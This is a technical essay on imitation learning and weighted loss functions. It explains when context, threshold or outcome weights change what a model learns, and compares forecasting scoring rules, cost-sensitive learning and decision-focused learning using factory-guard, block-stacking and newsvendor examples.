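The hesitant model departs from the operator on one shift in 10,000 and the jumpy model on about 14, so by that measure the hesitant model is the better copy. But the hesitant model's log loss on the broken-guard shift is 100 × log 2, or 69 nats. The jumpy model loses −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats, on each cold start, which is about 15 nats over all 69. Training on log loss therefore produces the jumpy model.

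If the shifts were twice as long, the hesitant model's loss would double, even though it would still depart from the operator on only one shift in 10,000. The jumpy model could then be wrong on twice as many shifts and still have the lower loss. This is why the multiplier C, which compares the squared distance of the trained model with that of the best model in the class, grows in proportion to length.

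Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, for a given level of confidence, C grows no faster than H log W, where H is the number of decisions and W is the largest ratio between the demonstrator's probability for an action and a model's. If W has no limit, neither does C, because a model that gives zero probability to even one action the demonstrator takes has infinite log loss.

However, most employers would prefer the jumpy model. On the shift with the broken guard, the hesitant model lets the machine run about 50 times while somebody is reaching in. The jumpy model makes 14 needless stops in 10,000 shifts. In this example log loss sacrifices accuracy in a more common context for accuracy in the rare, dangerous one, because the hesitant model's errors accumulate over 100 decisions, enough to outweigh the rarity of the shift. It did the reverse in the stop-button example, and the stakes affected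 neither result.

#### Would a weighted loss avoid the growth?

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a more general limit. For any length H, there is a task, a class of models and a demonstrator for which the expected squared distance is at least H/8 times that of the best model in the class, even with unlimited data. The theorem applies to any method that fixes the model's behaviour one decision at a time, in order, using only the demonstrator's behaviour up to that point. Minimising a sum of per-decision losses is such a method if the model has separate parameters for each decision.

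The proof uses a guessing game. The demonstrator always performs the same secret sequence of H binary actions. At each decision, the method must commit to a guess at the whole sequence, using information only about the part up to that decision. Each distinct guess adds one starting context in which the imitator fails. Someone who knew the sequence could guess it every time, and the imitator would fail in only one context out of 2^H. A step-by-step method will, on average, either make a number of distinct guesses proportional to H or fail completely so often that it does no better.

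The losses that Rohatgi and colleagues write out can vary from one decision to the next, but they contain no weight for the context. Their definition of the methods still allows one, because at each decision a method can use the demonstrator's behaviour so far in any way, including to give some recorded situations more weight than others. So the theorem also covers log loss with context weights. It doesn't cover weights that depend on what happens later, such as a higher weight for every decision in a shift that ended with an injury.

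We still can't infer much from the theorem about how well stakes weighting would work in practice. It concerns models with separate parameters for each decision, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every token. The best model in the construction also has an extremely small error, about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 decisions, so it remains negligible when multiplied by 12. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and finding a stronger construction is an open problem. The example with the hesitant and jumpy models involves much larger errors, but it applies only to log loss. The theorem also measures success by a distance that ignores stakes, whereas an employer who weights the loss has already decided that some departures from the operator matter more than others.

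In principle, C does not have to grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues show that it stays constant with the ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares pairs of models on whole recordings. The method uses a score between −1 and 1, so a hundred bad decisions in one shift have a limited effect. But it has to find the strongest rival to each candidate, which makes it impractical for large classes of models.

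Grouping the decisions into blocks of K is a compromise that reduces C to roughly H/K but requires much more computation as K increases. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for a simple class of linear models with two actions. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant C for such models, although one whose C grows with, say, the square root of H remains possible.

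In the factory example, the ρ-estimator would select the hesitant model, which imitates the demonstrator more closely but is more likely to cause someone to lose a hand.

### Copying somebody with different abilities

Paul Christiano describes a more basic mismatch in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds. The rest of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds, and it can reproduce the person's failures almost exactly. Since the person never stacks that slowly, the robot's best imitation under many natural measures of similarity is to fail every time.

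The appeal of copying is that the machine "never does anything you wouldn't do", as Christiano puts it. He argues that an imperfect imitator can't guarantee this, and that people shouldn't want it to in the block-stacking example, because the useful behaviour is stacking the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

One of the measures he mentions is the KL divergence between the robot's behaviour and the person's, and the result depends on its direction. The divergence from robot to person is infinite if the robot ever does something that the person never does, which rules out slow stacking. Always failing gives a divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats. Log loss corresponds to the divergence from person to robot, which is infinite if the robot never does something that the person sometimes does. Strictly speaking, every option open to the robot has infinite loss, because it can't stack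 the blocks in 3 seconds.

For a finite answer, suppose that a slow attempt has a tiny probability, η, of passing for a fast one. If the robot attempts to stack the blocks with probability s and otherwise copies the person's failure, its expected log loss is

−0.95 log s − 0.05 log(1 − s) − 0.95 log η.

The last term doesn't depend on s, so the minimum is at s = 0.95 no matter how small η is. The robot would try to stack the blocks as often as the person does, which is what Christiano wants.

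But the calculation also shows how log loss could cause harm. The value of η reflects how well the robot can continue after starting, but doesn't affect how often it starts. Suppose the operator sometimes opens the guard, clears a jam and closes the guard. An imitator that can open the guard but can't clear the jam would still learn to open it as often as she does. The measures in Christiano's example lead to a robot that doesn't try, whereas log loss can lead to one that starts jobs it can't finish. That is dangerous if the robot leaves the guard open, though starting does no harm if the robot is merely slow.

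Better training may solve these problems when the imitator lacks data or computing power, because a good enough predictor could learn to copy the person wherever it is capable of doing so. But training can't speed up a robot arm that is too slow, and even a predictor that has learned everything it can still needs some way to behave when it can't match the person.

Another reply is to change the demonstrations. Christiano suggests imagining that the person operates the machine by remote control, to make sense of what a person would do in its place. Recording people who actually worked this way would solve the block-stacking problem, since the recordings would show the robot's arm taking 10 seconds. He also suggests that other AI systems could help the demonstrator with tasks that are hard to control by hand. These changes narrow the gap in physical abilities, but they don't give the imitator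 the person's judgement.

Christiano's fallback on Arbital is to train the machine to maximise something. It could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or choose the actions that a rater scores as the best reproductions of the intended behaviour. A rater could give a slow, successful stack a high score and an abandoned jam a low one. Christiano considers this approach sensible and the only one that people really understand so far. He still thinks direct imitation is worth trying to fix, because maximisation has its own problems, such as the rater's score being a proxy.

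## Which weights keep the demonstrator as the target, and which change it?

Reweighting the loss can move an imitator's errors away from dangerous situations, but some weights also change which behaviour minimises the loss. With those weights, even an imitator with unlimited data and model capacity would learn to act differently from the demonstrator.

Context weights and threshold weights keep the demonstrator as the target, but outcome weights usually don't. A context weight depends only on the situation the model sees, such as a sensor reading that shows a hand near the blade. A threshold weight depends on a level of probability, so the gap between 1% and 2% might count for more than the gap between 50% and 51%. An outcome weight depends on what the demonstrator did.

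### Weights on the situation

Suppose the employer multiplies the loss in each context x by a positive number w(x). The expected log loss becomes

Σ f(x) × w(x) × [unpredictability in x + misfit in x],

where f(x) is again how often the context occurs in the recordings. The imitator can't affect the unpredictability. The misfit is never negative, and it is zero only if the imitator's probabilities equal the operator's. Since every f(x) × w(x) is positive, the sum is lowest exactly when the misfit is zero in every context. This is true whether a weight is 2 or 2 million, and it is true for any strictly proper rule, because each has a misfit with the same property.

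Giving a situation a weight of 10 has the same effect on the expected loss as including ten times as many recordings of it, with the operator behaving as she always does. Waghmare and Ziegel's result about context-dependent forecasts holds for every distribution of contexts, so it covers the reweighted one. They also prove the converse, that a rule must be proper if it makes the true probabilities optimal for every distribution of contexts.

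The proof requires positive weights. If a context has a weight of zero, errors there don't add to the training loss, so the imitator could do anything in that context. The weight also can't depend on the imitator's own forecast. Suppose the employer multiplies the loss by the imitator's estimate of how likely a stop is, reasoning that moments when a stop is likely are dangerous. As that estimate approaches zero, the weighted loss does too, whatever the operator does, so training would produce an imitator that hardly ever stops the machine.

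If the imitator can match the operator everywhere, context weights don't change where training ends up. They had a large effect in the stop-button example only because that imitator had to use one rate for every situation. They also make estimates noisier when data are limited. With a weight of 99 on 100 critical recordings and a weight of 1 on 9,900 routine ones, an estimate of a single shared rate is about as noisy as an unweighted estimate from 396 recordings (if individual recordings are equally noisy), because the 100 critical recordings carry half the total weight.

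### Weights on probability levels

Elliott and colleagues described a proper rule for a yes/no event as a weighted average of the losses of people with different decision thresholds. This representation shows why a threshold weight can't change the target. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Savage (1971), and credit Schervish (1989) with its most general form.

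Take a person who acts if the forecast p is above c, and who loses c from a false alarm and 1 − c from a miss. Let ω(c) be the weight on people with threshold c. If the operator stops the machine, everybody with a threshold above p has missed it, and their total loss is

∫ (1 − c) ω(c) dc, from c = p to c = 1.

If she lets it run, everybody with a threshold below p has raised a false alarm, and their total loss is

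∫ c ω(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = p.

With a constant weight of 2, the two integrals equal (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score. With ω(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the 1 − c cancels in the upper integral and the c cancels in the lower one, leaving −log p and −log(1 − p), which is log loss.

Let q be the true probability of a stop. A person with threshold c has the lowest expected loss if p is on the same side of c as q. The forecast p = q meets this condition for everyone, so it also minimizes any weighted average of their expected losses. An error harms only the people whose thresholds lie between p and q. The rule is therefore proper for any non-negative ω, and strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight.

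Even unweighted log loss therefore gives some thresholds more weight than others. The total weight it gives to a range of thresholds equals the difference in log-odds between the two ends. The range from 0.1% to 1% gets as much weight as the range from 9% to 50%, whereas the Brier score gives the second range about 45 times as much as the first. Buja and colleagues think log loss relies heavily on extreme probabilities. The loss used in boosting, a method that combines many simple models, relies on them even more. Its weight at threshold c is proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)) raised to the power 3/2. Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting works well despite this loss, not because of it.

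Buja and colleagues recommend concentrating the weight around the threshold that matters for the decision, which they call tailoring. Hand and Vinciotti did something similar in 2003 by giving more weight to observations whose estimated probability was close to the threshold. Multiplying the loss by weights that depend on the forecast can change the target, but Hand and Vinciotti used their weights in the fitting algorithm instead. The slope of the expected loss is (p − q) × ω(p), and multiplying it by a positive number still leaves it zero at p = q. Buja and colleagues show that the procedure amounts to minimising a proper rule with most of its threshold weight near the chosen level. They expect tailoring to help most with simple models, such as linear ones, and least with flexible ones.

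Philosophers have used Schervish's theorem to ask how a person should measure the accuracy of her beliefs. *A pragmatist's guide to epistemic utility* (2017) concludes that a practically rational person will use a strictly proper rule, and that the right one for her depends on the decisions she expects to face.

An imitator, however, may not compare its forecast with any threshold. If it predicts a 10% chance that the operator would stop the machine, it may stop the machine 10% of the time. The cost ratio behind c then has no direct meaning, and the threshold weight only determines which probability errors training penalizes most.

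The employer can also use a different proper rule in each context, for instance one that emphasises low probabilities when a hand is near the blade, and the Brier score when the machine is empty. The misfit in each context is still zero only for an exact match, so the proof for context weights also applies here.

### Weights on the action

The employer might instead multiply the loss by 99 whenever the operator stops the machine, on the grounds that the stops are what matter. Let q(a) be the probability that she takes action a in some context, p(a) the imitator's probability for it, and w(a) the weight. The expected loss is

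−Σ w(a) q(a) log p(a),

with the sum running over actions. Let Z = Σ w(a) q(a), which is the average weight, and let

q*(a) = w(a) q(a) / Z.

The numbers q*(a) add up to one, so they are probabilities, and the expected loss equals

Z × [−Σ q*(a) log p(a)].

Apart from the constant Z, this is the ordinary log loss for copying someone who acts with probabilities q*, so the loss is lowest at the tilted target, p = q*, not at p = q.

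If the operator stops the machine 10% of the time, the weighted amounts are 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 for stopping and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for running. The imitator learns to stop it 9.9/10.8 of the time, or 92%. For a yes/no action, weighting multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two weights. Here that ratio is 99, so the odds of stopping go from 1:9 to 11:1.

| Operator stops | Imitator stops, with stops weighted 99 to 1 |
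|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

These figures describe a perfect fit to the weighted loss, so they don't result from too little data or too simple a model. *Weighted scoring rules*, a documentation page for the forecasting software scoringrules, gives the same formula for any proper rule and credits it to Gneiting and Ranjan. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) write in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* that the weighted score is proper only if the weight is constant.

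Such weights are common in practice. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) study a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1. They point out that a model trained this way will inflate its predictions. Developers can apply the weight in the loss or by resampling the data so that the important class appears more often.

In diagnosis, the inflation can be useful. If missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold for treatment is a true probability of 1%, and the tilted probability is above 50% exactly when the true probability is above 1%. A doctor who treats every patient with an output above 50% will therefore make the right decisions. Anyone who knows the weights can also undo the tilt by dividing the odds by 99.

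A 92% chance of stopping the machine is harder to justify for an imitator that samples its actions from its probabilities. It differs from the operator's own rate, and someone who loses 99 by missing one of the operator's stops and 1 by adding a needless one would minimize expected loss by stopping the machine every time.

Outcome weights are easy to introduce by accident. If the employer makes ten copies of every recording in which the sensor shows a hand near the blade, he is using a context weight, but if he copies every recorded stop ten times, he is using an outcome weight. He might describe both as giving the important data more prominence. A weight is an outcome weight if the recording would have been weighted differently had the operator done something else.

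Weights assigned in hindsight often change the target. When recordings of the same action in the same context have different weights, the derivation still works with w(a) replaced by their average. So the target stays the same exactly when the average weight is the same for every action the operator takes in that context.

Suppose the employer gives a weight of 10 to every shift that ended in an injury and 1 to every other shift, hoping to make the imitator more accurate on dangerous shifts. When the guard slips, the operator stops the machine 98% of the time. The other 2% of the time she is too slow and lets it run, and half of those lapses injure somebody. The average weight is therefore 1 for stopping the machine and 5.5 for letting it run. The imitator's target becomes letting it run about 10% of the time (0.11/1.09), five times as often as the operator does.

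### When weighted imitation becomes reward maximisation

Consider reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Suppose that the reference is the demonstrator, that r(a) is the reward for action a, and that β sets the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

The second sum is the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator. Now choose the weights w(a) = exp(r(a)/β), so that r(a) = β log w(a). Substituting this into the objective and combining the logarithms gives

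β log Z − β Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q*(a)),

where Z and q* are the average weight and tilted target from before. The imitator can't change β log Z. The remaining sum is the KL divergence from the imitator to the tilted target, which is zero if p = q* and positive otherwise. So the best policy for the penalised reward is exactly the tilted target.

Conversely, any set of positive weights on actions corresponds to a reward of β log w(a), even if nobody meant to supply one. Weighting stops 99 to 1 is equivalent to giving the imitator a reward of 4.6β for every stop. An employer who chose those weights only to get accurate predictions of the stops would, in effect, be rewarding the imitator for stopping.

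Training can then favor bad answers that have high rewards. In the earlier three-answer example, the worst answer had the highest reward, and the demonstrator gave it 2% of the time. With β = 0.005, weights of exp(r/β) would raise its probability in the training target to 69%.

Weighted imitation still rules out any action the operator never takes, because q(a) is then zero and no weight can make the tilted probability positive. Optimizing a reward without a penalty does not rule out such actions. But weighted imitation gives little protection against actions that are merely rare, because a reward advantage of 14β can make a one-in-a-million action more likely than not.

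The two methods have the same optimum, but they can produce different imitators when the imitator can't reach the tilted target. The direction of the KL divergence then matters, as it did for the block-stacking robot. Weighted log loss severely penalises leaving out an action that the target includes, while the penalised reward severely penalises including one that the target nearly excludes.

They also differ if an action's reward depends on chance and the developer weights each recording by the reward it happened to receive. Suppose one action always earns 1, while another earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. With β = 0.5, the average weight is 7.4 for the safe action and 27.8 for the gamble. The penalised reward treats the actions alike because their expected rewards are equal, but the weighted loss multiplies the gamble's odds against the safe action by 3.8.

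### Stakes that the model can't see

The line between context and outcome weights is less clear if the person assigning the weights has information that is missing from the model's input. Suppose a driver's recordings include many scenes that are identical in that input. In 20% of them, the driver glimpses a sign of hidden danger, such as the feet of a child behind a parked van, and brakes. She drives on in the rest. A labeller who knows which scenes were dangerous gives them a weight of 10.

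The model's inputs don't distinguish the scenes, so given those inputs the weight is 10 whenever the driver brakes and 1 whenever she doesn't. The weighted amounts are 0.2 × 10 = 2 for braking and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for driving on, so the imitator learns to brake in 2/2.8, or 71%, of all the scenes. The labeller might still reasonably think of this as a context weight, since it depends on the scene and not on what the driver did.

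The size of the shift depends on how closely the driver's actions follow the hidden stakes. If she notices only half the dangers and never brakes otherwise, she brakes in 10% of scenes and the imitator in 36%. If she can't see the dangers either, and brakes in 20% of scenes regardless, she brakes equally often in dangerous and safe scenes, so the imitator's rate stays at 20%.

Braking in 20% of the scenes isn't obviously better than braking in 71%. An imitator that brakes in a random 20% matches the driver's overall rate but misses four-fifths of the dangers. If a missed danger counts as a loss of 10 and a needless stop as a loss of 1, the average loss per scene is 1.76 when the imitator brakes 20% of the time, 1.14 at 71%, and 0.80 if it always brakes. By this measure, the tilt toward braking is an improvement but doesn't go far enough. The improvement depends on the labeller's figure of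 10, just as a reward would.

A labeller who wants to keep the driver as the target can average the weights over all the scenes that look the same to the model. Here the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Giving each of these scenes a weight of 2.8 makes them count more in training than scenes on an empty road, without changing how often the imitator should brake in them. With real data, the labeller would have to estimate which scenes look alike to the model, so the average would be less certain.

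Giving the model the missing information is better when possible. With a sensor that detects the child, the weight becomes a true context weight, and the imitator can learn to brake in the dangerous scenes and drive on in the others.

### How forecasters repaired the weighted log score

Forecasters ran into the tilted target when they tried to emphasise extreme events. In 2007, Amisano and Giacomini proposed multiplying log loss by a weight that depends on the outcome. Holzmann and Klar (2017) recount in *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation* that two later papers, one by Diks and colleagues and one by Gneiting and Ranjan, found this score improper and proposed replacements.

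In the extreme case where only disasters count, a forecaster scores best by always predicting one. This is known as the forecaster's dilemma (scoringrules). Ólafsdóttir and colleagues add that a forecast's users should ideally choose the weights, so that the forecaster can't benefit from exaggerating.

One repair by Diks and colleagues is the conditional likelihood score. It tilts the imitator's forecast by the same weights before scoring it, which gives a loss of

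−w(a) log( p(a) / Σ w(b) p(b) ),

where a is the action that occurred and b runs over all the actions. (The full tilted forecast has another w(a) inside the logarithm, but that doesn't depend on the forecast.) The loss is lowest when the tilted forecast equals the tilted target, which happens if the imitator matches the operator. Holzmann and Klar prove that the same construction works with any proper rule.

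This score can fail to identify the operator, though, if some weights are zero. Suppose she lets the machine run 90% of the time, taps the gauge 5%, eases the speed down 4% and stops the machine 1%, and the employer weights the last two actions 1 and the others 0. The score then depends only on the 4:1 ratio between easing down and stopping, so an imitator that eases down 80% of the time and stops the machine 20% scores the same as a perfect copy. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, recommends scores of this kind only if every weight is positive or the events of interest aren't rare, because the scores are undefined if a forecast gives those events zero probability.

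The censored likelihood score, also by Diks and colleagues, removes this ambiguity. With the same weights of 1 and 0, the loss is −log p(a) if the operator eases down or stops the machine. If she does anything else, the loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability the imitator gave to all the other actions. To minimize the expected loss, the imitator must match the 4% and the 1%, but it can divide the other 95% between running and tapping in any way.

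The censored score addresses the complaint that log loss weights the pressure gauge as heavily as the stop button. Used alone, however, it would permit an imitator that taps the gauge 95% of the time. The employer could prevent this by adding a little ordinary log loss, since the true probabilities minimise both. But if stopping and running are the only actions and stopping is the one of interest, the censored score is the same as ordinary log loss and adds no emphasis.

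Holzmann and Klar also discuss a penalised score that Pelenis proposed in 2014:

−w(a) log p(a) − w(a) + Σ w(b) p(b).

The final sum charges the imitator for putting probability on heavily weighted actions, which cancels the incentive to exaggerate them. Its expected value is

Σ w(a) × [p(a) − q(a) log p(a) − q(a)],

and each bracket is lowest at p(a) = q(a), whatever the weights are.

For a yes/no action, Schervish's theorem implies that every proper rule amounts to a threshold weight, so any successful repair must too. With stops weighted 99 to 1, the conditional score multiplies log loss's weight at threshold c by 99/(1 + 98c), and the penalised score multiplies it by 99 − 98c.

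| Threshold | Conditional score | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 times log loss | 99 times log loss |
| 1% | 50 | 98 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 50 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 |

Both scores keep the target at 10% for an operator who stops the machine 10% of the time. They reflect the employer's concern about stops by emphasising low probabilities, and the conditional score does this much more strongly. As the threshold rises from 0.1% to 50%, the conditional score's multiplier falls by a factor of about 45, while the penalised score's multiplier only halves. The penalised score equals 99 times the low-threshold rule that Elliott and colleagues studied, plus their high-threshold rule.

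Gneiting and Ranjan's repair is for outcomes on a numerical scale, such as how far the operator reduces the machine's speed. The unweighted version takes the Brier score for each question of the form "will the reduction be at most z?" and adds up the scores over all values of z. Gneiting and Ranjan give some values of z more weight than others. The score stays proper because each part is a Brier score. (The literature calls this threshold weighting too, but z is a level of the outcome, whereas c is a probability.)

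#### Do the repaired scores help?

If one of two competing forecasts is exactly right, ordinary log loss gives the most powerful test for finding it. Holzmann and Klar attribute this point to Lerch and colleagues, who found no systematic benefit from weighted scores in their simulations. Holzmann and Klar reply that the benefit appears when both forecasts are wrong in different places, as is usual in practice.

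They demonstrate this with data from a standard normal distribution. One forecast is correct above zero but gives extreme negative values too much probability, and the other is its mirror image. With 100 observations, a test based on log loss favours the forecast that is correct above zero in about 2.5% of simulations, the rate expected by chance. The censored score, restricted to values above a cutoff near zero, favours it in about 60%. The conditional score does badly when the cutoff is high because very few observations exceed it, and an employer with four recorded stops would have the same problem.

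These simulations compare finished forecasts and don't train any models. Waghmare and Ziegel note that scores designed for particular kinds of outcome have proved useful for evaluation but that few people have used them to fit models. The algebra guarantees that a repaired score has the right target, but not that training on it will produce a better imitator.

### Importance that depends on the truth

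Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, raises the same problem for epistemic utility theory, a branch of philosophy that evaluates a person's degrees of belief by their accuracy and requires the measure of accuracy to be proper. Some propositions matter more than others, and how much they matter can depend on what the world is like. For example, whether the guard has slipped matters more if it has. Levinstein argues that normal measures of accuracy become improper when importance varies in this way, and that the theory has no good solution.

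A condition that Buja and colleagues give for smooth proper rules helps to explain why. Let A(p) be how steeply the loss falls as p rises if the event happens, and B(p) how steeply it rises if the event doesn't happen. Every such rule must satisfy

p × A(p) = (1 − p) × B(p).

For log loss, A(p) is 1/p and B(p) is 1/(1 − p), so both sides equal 1. If the event is 99 times as important when it happens, the natural step is to multiply A(p) by 99 and leave B(p) alone. The two sides are then no longer equal, so the person can improve her expected score by reporting a probability she doesn't believe.

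Pelenis's score satisfies the condition by making the loss steeper in both cases. At a forecast of 10%, A rises from 10 under log loss to 892, and B rises from 1.1 to 99.1, so both grow about 89-fold. The score stays proper, but the extra weight no longer applies only when the event happens, because errors at this forecast count about 89 times as much even when the guard is in place.

The same restriction applies to imitation. The employer can penalize errors near a 10% chance of stopping as heavily as he likes, but he has to do so both when the operator lets the machine run and when she stops it. If he increases the penalty only when she stops it, she is no longer the target.

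## When does building costs into training improve decisions?

The models in the examples so far were meant to copy the operator. Many models instead predict a fact about the world, and a separate rule turns the prediction into a decision. Suppose the factory's model predicts whether the guard has slipped, and the machine stops if the probability is high enough. The employer can then judge the model by the cost of its decisions. Assume for now that he knows the cost of each kind of mistake, which is the most favourable case for weighting. He still has to decide whether to use the costs during training or only afterwards.

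### Cost-sensitive learning

Suppose that missing a slipped guard is 99 times as bad as stopping the machine needlessly. Then, as in the pneumonia example, it is best to stop the machine whenever the probability that the guard has slipped is above 1%. Charles Elkan derived a general formula for such thresholds in 2001. As Autor and colleagues relate, his point was that it can be best to act as if something is true even when it probably isn't.

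The simplest way to use the costs is after-training weighting: train the model with ordinary log loss, then stop the machine whenever the predicted probability is above 1%. Alternatively, the employer can put the costs into the loss. Elkan worked out the weight that makes a classifier with a threshold of t act as if its threshold were c. The loss on examples without a slip has to be multiplied by

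[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − t) / t].

For c = 1% and t = 50%, this is 1/99, which is the same as weighting the slips 99 to 1. If the probabilities are perfect, the two methods lead to the same decisions.

Pedro Domingos's MetaCost algorithm (1999) applies the costs between two rounds of training. It trains a model, relabels every training example with the decision that has the lowest expected cost according to that model, and trains a final classifier on the new labels. If the costs change, the employer has to retrain the classifier, whereas weighting after training only requires changing the threshold.

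The weight makes the training step larger when the guard had slipped and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The model turns its sensor readings into log-odds, z, and then into a probability of a slip, p. The slope of log loss with respect to z is p − 1 if the guard had slipped and p if it hadn't, and training moves z in the direction opposite to the slope. Suppose the model gives a 2% chance of a slip. If the guard had slipped, the slope is −0.98 without the weight and about −97 with a weight of 99, so training raises z. If the guard was in place, the slope is 0.02 with either method, so training lowers z.

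If the guard slips in 2% of such situations, the unweighted pushes balance on average when the prediction is 2%, so it stays there. With the weight, the average upward push at 2% is about 99 times the downward one, so the prediction rises until it reaches the tilted target, 67%.

With more than two classes, one weight per class can't express that some wrong answers are less harmful than others. Mistaking pneumonia for a disease with similar treatment, for example, may matter less than mistaking it for good health. To account for this, Autor and colleagues sum the log losses for all possible labels, each multiplied by how useful that label would be given the true one.

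### Decision-focused learning

Cost-sensitive learning still scores the prediction, whereas decision-focused learning scores the resulting decision. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) defines the decision loss as the cost of the decision taken minus the cost of the best decision in hindsight. Route planning is a typical application. The model predicts the travel time on each road, a solver finds the fastest route according to those predictions, and the loss is how much longer that route takes than the one that was actually fastest.

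The slope of this loss is zero at almost every prediction, so it gives no direction for adjusting the prediction in training. Suppose the factory's model gives a 0.5% chance of a slip, below the 1% threshold, and the guard had slipped. The decision loss is 99. Raising the prediction to 0.6% wouldn't change the decision, so the loss would still be 99. Liu shows that the same happens whenever the costs are linear in the uncertain quantities and the possible decisions are the corners of a region with flat sides. The loss then jumps at the boundaries where the best decision changes and is constant everywhere else.

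Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute. The best-known example is the SPO+ loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas (SPO stands for "smart predict-then-optimize"). For a yes/no decision, a simple substitute is to pretend during training that the machine stops with probability

s = o² / (o² + (1/99)²),

where o is the predicted odds of a slip, p/(1 − p), and 1/99 is the odds at the threshold. If the guard had slipped, the expected cost is 99(1 − s), and its slope in the log-odds is −198 × s(1 − s).

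| Prediction when the guard had slipped | Upward push from log loss | Upward push from the smoothed decision loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 31 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Log loss pushes both predictions upwards with similar force. The smoothed decision loss strongly affects the prediction that leads to the wrong decision and barely affects the one already far above the threshold. In the threshold weighting that Elliott and colleagues describe, the exact decision loss puts all its weight on a threshold of 1%. Predictions of 2% and 60% therefore get the same score, so the employer can't rely on such a model's probabilities if the costs later change.

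Concentrating on the decision threshold helps if the model can't fit the data everywhere. Liu gives an example with two routes, one that always costs 1 and one whose cost varies with a feature, x, such as the weather. The choice of route should change at about x = 1. A straight line fitted by least squares predicts the variable cost well overall, but it crosses 1 at about x = 4, so it recommends the wrong route when x is between about 1 and 4. Another line fits the data worse but crosses at about x = 1, so it leads to nearly optimal decisions.

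In such problems, new data are most useful where they could change the decision. Liu suggests collecting data where plausible predictions would lead to different decisions, which may not be where the predictions are least certain.

### When the model has the wrong form

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing a model's parameters. Maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising log loss, fits a probability distribution to the data, and the user then takes the best decision for that distribution. An integrated method instead works out the decision that each parameter setting would lead to, and selects the setting whose decision would have cost least on the recorded data.

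One example is the newsvendor problem, in which a shop decides how many newspapers to order before it knows the demand. Suppose a missed sale costs the shop nine times as much as an unsold newspaper. The best order is then the quantity that demand exceeds on only 10% of days. If the shop's model assumes that demand follows an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is the mean, the best order is about 2.3 times the mean.

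If demand is in fact spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best order is 90, with an expected cost of 45 per day. Maximum likelihood correctly estimates the mean as 50, but this leads to an order of 115 newspapers, which is more than the shop can ever sell and raises the expected cost to 65 per day. The integrated method estimates the mean as 39, which is too low, but leads to the best order of 90.

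If demand really is exponential, both methods would recommend the right order with unlimited data. With limited data, maximum likelihood makes better use of it, because every day's sales contribute to the average. The integrated method effectively orders the 90th percentile of recorded demand, which depends on a few busy days. With 100 days of data, the approximate results are:

| True demand | Lowest possible cost per day | Average extra cost, maximum likelihood | Average extra cost, integrated method |
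|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with mean 50, as the model assumes | 115 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Even between 0 and 100 | 45 | 20 | 0.5 |

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the same trade-off holds much more generally. They call the extra cost "regret" and split it into a part that remains even with unlimited data, a part that shrinks as 1/√n, and a part that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of observations.

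The part that remains is never larger for the integrated method, because that method looks for the lowest cost the model can achieve.

The part of the extra cost that shrinks with √n is zero for the integrated method. Its parameters approach the point of lowest achievable cost, where the slope is zero, so a small error in them has almost no effect on the cost. Maximum likelihood may settle on parameters where the slope isn't zero, and the same error then matters more. In the example with evenly spread demand, the extra cost of maximum likelihood would typically vary by about 7 in either direction with 100 days of data.

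Maximum likelihood can do better on the part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it does if the model has the right form.

Elmachtoub and colleagues measure misspecification by the difference between the two methods' regret with unlimited data, which they call δ. In the newsvendor example, δ is 20 if demand is evenly spread and zero if demand is exponential. A second measure, B₀, is an upper limit on how much the curvature and variability of the log-likelihood and the cost differ between the true distribution and the fitted one.

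If δ is large, the integrated method is clearly better with a reasonable amount of data. If δ and B₀ are both small, maximum likelihood can make very large regrets less likely. A 2023 paper by Elmachtoub and others considered only the limit of unlimited data, where the better method switches as soon as the model is even slightly wrong. The newer results show that the switch is gradual.

It therefore takes less misspecification to favour the integrated method when there is more data. In the newsvendor example, when the model is nearly right, random error adds about 92/n more to the average cost of the integrated method than to that of maximum likelihood. With 100 days of data, the integrated method has the lower average cost once δ exceeds about 0.9, less than 1% of the lowest possible cost. With 10,000 days, a δ of about 0.009 is enough.

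Hu, Kallus and Mao made a similar comparison in 2022 for costs that are linear in the uncertain quantities, as in route planning. Liu cites their work among papers on why decision-focused learning can be slower when the model has the right form. Turning a prediction into a decision discards much of the information in the data, since many travel times lead to the same route. Losing that information helps if it would have distorted a bad model, but a good model could have used it to improve.

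The theorems of Elmachtoub and colleagues assume independent observations, a fixed number of parameters, and costs that vary smoothly with those parameters. They also assume that training finds the best parameters, which gradient descent may not do for neural networks.

### An experiment with chest X-rays and photographs

In experiments by Autor and colleagues, putting known costs into the loss of a modern neural network made it do worse by the standard those costs set. This contradicts what they call the "aligned learning premise", the usual expectation that a model trained on what people care about should do better by that standard.

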